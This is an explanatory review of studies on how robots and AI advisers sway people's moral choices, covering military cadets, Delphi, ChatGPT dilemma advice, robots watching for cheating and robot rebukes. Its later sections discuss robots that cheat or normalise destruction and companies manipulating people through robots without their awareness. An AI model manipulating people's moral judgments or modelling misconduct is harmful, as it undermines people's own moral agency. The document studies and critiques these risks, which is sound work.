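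Most tests of robot advisers last minutes, but for *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 US military cadets over three months. Each cadet worked through simulated missions with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a Furhat, a robot with a humanlike face, for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

At the end, the cadets chose among five ways of dividing the deaths in an imagined war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. The assistant then recommended in writing the option with the fewest deaths overall, and the cadets chose again. Finally, it recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and the cadets chose a third time.

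After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. Of these 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation. The robot and the human had about the same influence at both points. By the end, 19 cadets protected civilians more than they had at the start, and one protected them less.

No group made the three choices without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked again or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. All the cadets also heard the recommendations in the same order. The second one may have been so effective because it came last or because most cadets already leaned toward protecting civilians.

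The cadets' written reasons suggest that the robot influenced them mainly by drawing their attention to a consideration. After the first recommendation, 49% of those with a robot mentioned saving the most lives, compared with 22% after the second. People can adopt a robot's way of framing a choice even if they reject it as a moral authority. Few cadets said that they were simply following the assistant, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

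Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments in which other soldiers tended to be averse to a machine's advice. The 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. Their aversion was strongest when an attack would do a lot of collateral damage, although features that explained the advice reduced the aversion. This research differs from the cadet study in so many ways that it is hard to say why the results differed. The cadets had known their adviser for months and were choosing in an imaginary war, while the Israeli participants were judging the output of a targeting tool, which gives a soldier a more obvious reason to check for mistakes.

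Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice sometimes favored the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, and it swayed people's judgments more than they realized, according to the French-language site Pieuvre.

### Delphi in a robot's body

In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (Momen et al., 2023), participants questioned Delphi, an AI model trained to answer moral questions, to find out whether it was morally competent and could be trusted. Delphi answered through either a humanlike robot or a web page.

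Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness. But they also found both lacking because Delphi could not justify its judgments, and they had little intention of relying on such a system in the future. High trust ratings therefore don't show that people would follow a robot's moral advice. The complaint makes sense, since someone who disagrees with an unexplained judgment has no reasoning to examine.

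Newer language models can give reasons. Scientific American reports a study in which students, ethics experts and online evaluators saw no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. A robot running such a model would answer the participants' main objection, though even a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

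### Being watched, and seeing a robot misbehave

A robot may affect people's honesty without giving advice. In a doctoral thesis on cheating, Petisca found that people cheated less near a robot that only looked at them, but not near one that made small talk. Participants who did the task at home cheated equally whether they were alone or had a video of a robot looking at them. A robot that showed it was aware of the participant's actions reduced cheating over the course of a game. Prompting participants to think of themselves in terms of their relationships did not strengthen this effect.

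These results suggest that people behave better when a robot in the room might notice what they do, which could help explain why Kim and colleagues' robot on video had so little effect. But a person who stops cheating because a robot is looking may start again when it turns away. The robot has raised the risk of being caught but may not have changed the person's view of cheating, so a care home that used robots this way would be relying on surveillance.

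Robots can also set a bad example. Tossell and colleagues cite studies in which robots that cheated or were rude made people uncomfortable and less willing to rely on them. Those studies measured what people thought of the robot, and people who dislike a robot for cheating may still learn from it that cheating benefits the cheater. The clearest evidence that a robot's conduct can weaken a norm still comes from the robot that asked which computer it should destroy. People found the destruction more permissible after hearing the question.

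### Speaking up after an insult

Robots might also enforce norms between people. Malte Jung and colleagues (2015) had a robot step in during a team task after one member had insulted another. Teams tend to leave such insults unaddressed, and the robot's intervention made them more aware of the conflict. That awareness helps if the team can then deal with the insult, but it could make things worse for a victim who would rather move on.

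Some people insult the robot itself. If a robot with a female voice answers sexist abuse politely or playfully, it repeats the stereotype that women should put up with such treatment. Katie Winkle and colleagues (2022) compared reactions to other kinds of reply in the United States, Sweden and Japan. Jackson, one of the researchers, reports part of the study and considers a couple of reply styles promising for avoiding the stereotype without damaging the robot's credibility. Participants judged replies to somebody else's abuse, so their reactions don't show whether a sharp reply would stop the abuser, who may be the person least likely to find the robot credible.

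Whether people welcome a robot's rebuke seems to depend on how serious the offense is, since viewers of the Battleship videos liked the robot less only when it rebuked a minor request. Even a fitting rebuke did not change the viewers' moral views, but such a rebuke may still be worthwhile if it stops the act or shows the victim that somebody objected.

A robot's rebuke can also affect people who never meet the robot, through what Wen, Kim and colleagues call "ripple effects". For example, a nurse who picks up a robot's way of objecting to gossip about patients may use it with colleagues on another ward. A bad habit learned from a robot could spread the same way.

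### Whether robots should influence people's morals

Supporters of robot advisers argue that a robot among people influences them whether or not its designers intend it to. If it says nothing while a visitor mocks a confused patient, the people present may take its silence to mean that the mockery is acceptable. On this view, a robot that can recognize the offense has a duty to speak up. Kim and colleagues also argued in 2021 that robots could do more good by preventing violations than by repairing the damage, partly because people don't necessarily see a robot as judging them. Their later evidence of reactance weakens that last point.

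Critics worry that people will come to rely on machines and lose some of their own moral skill. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson warns that AI decision support may undermine human moral agency because people rely too much on its output and treat it as if it were human. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* frames the issue in terms of phronesis, the practical wisdom to see what matters morally in a situation and to justify one's actions under pressure. It considers discussion after an exercise essential because this is how trainees turn performance into character.

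The experiments so far don't show whether moral skill declines. Tossell and colleagues' cadets worked with their assistants for three months but faced the war dilemma only at the end, so nobody knows whether they reasoned better or worse than when they started. A study could test this by having one group make decisions with an adviser for a year and another group without one, then giving both groups new dilemmas to resolve without help.

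Manipulation is a more immediate concern, because people seem to underestimate how much advice moves them. The null results on cheating do little to ease this concern. A robot that fails to talk people out of taking money might still talk them into it, since they already want to take it. Companies could also influence people without persuading them, for example through a robot's gaze or by surrounding a child with a group of robots.

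Who sets the norms matters especially in role ethics. According to Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?*, the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim proposes that we think of robots as bearers of rites, or role obligations, rather than rights. This avoids the dispute about whether machines deserve rights and suits a robot with a clear job, but someone has to decide what each role requires. If a care home's management writes the robot's messages, the robot could tell residents that "a good resident doesn't keep ringing the bell." That is also role-based advice, and it might work better than a rule because it appeals to the resident's wish to belong. A manufacturer that wrote the same description of a good resident for thousands of homes would have more influence over what counts as a good resident than any single community.

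Residents and staff could write and review such messages, as Malle and colleagues propose for norms in general. Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisers present competing values together instead of one after the other. Their results support this, since most of the cadets who followed the first recommendation also followed the second. If a nurse asked a robot whether to give another painkiller, it would then mention both the patient's pain and the risk of an overdose, and leave the nurse to weigh them.
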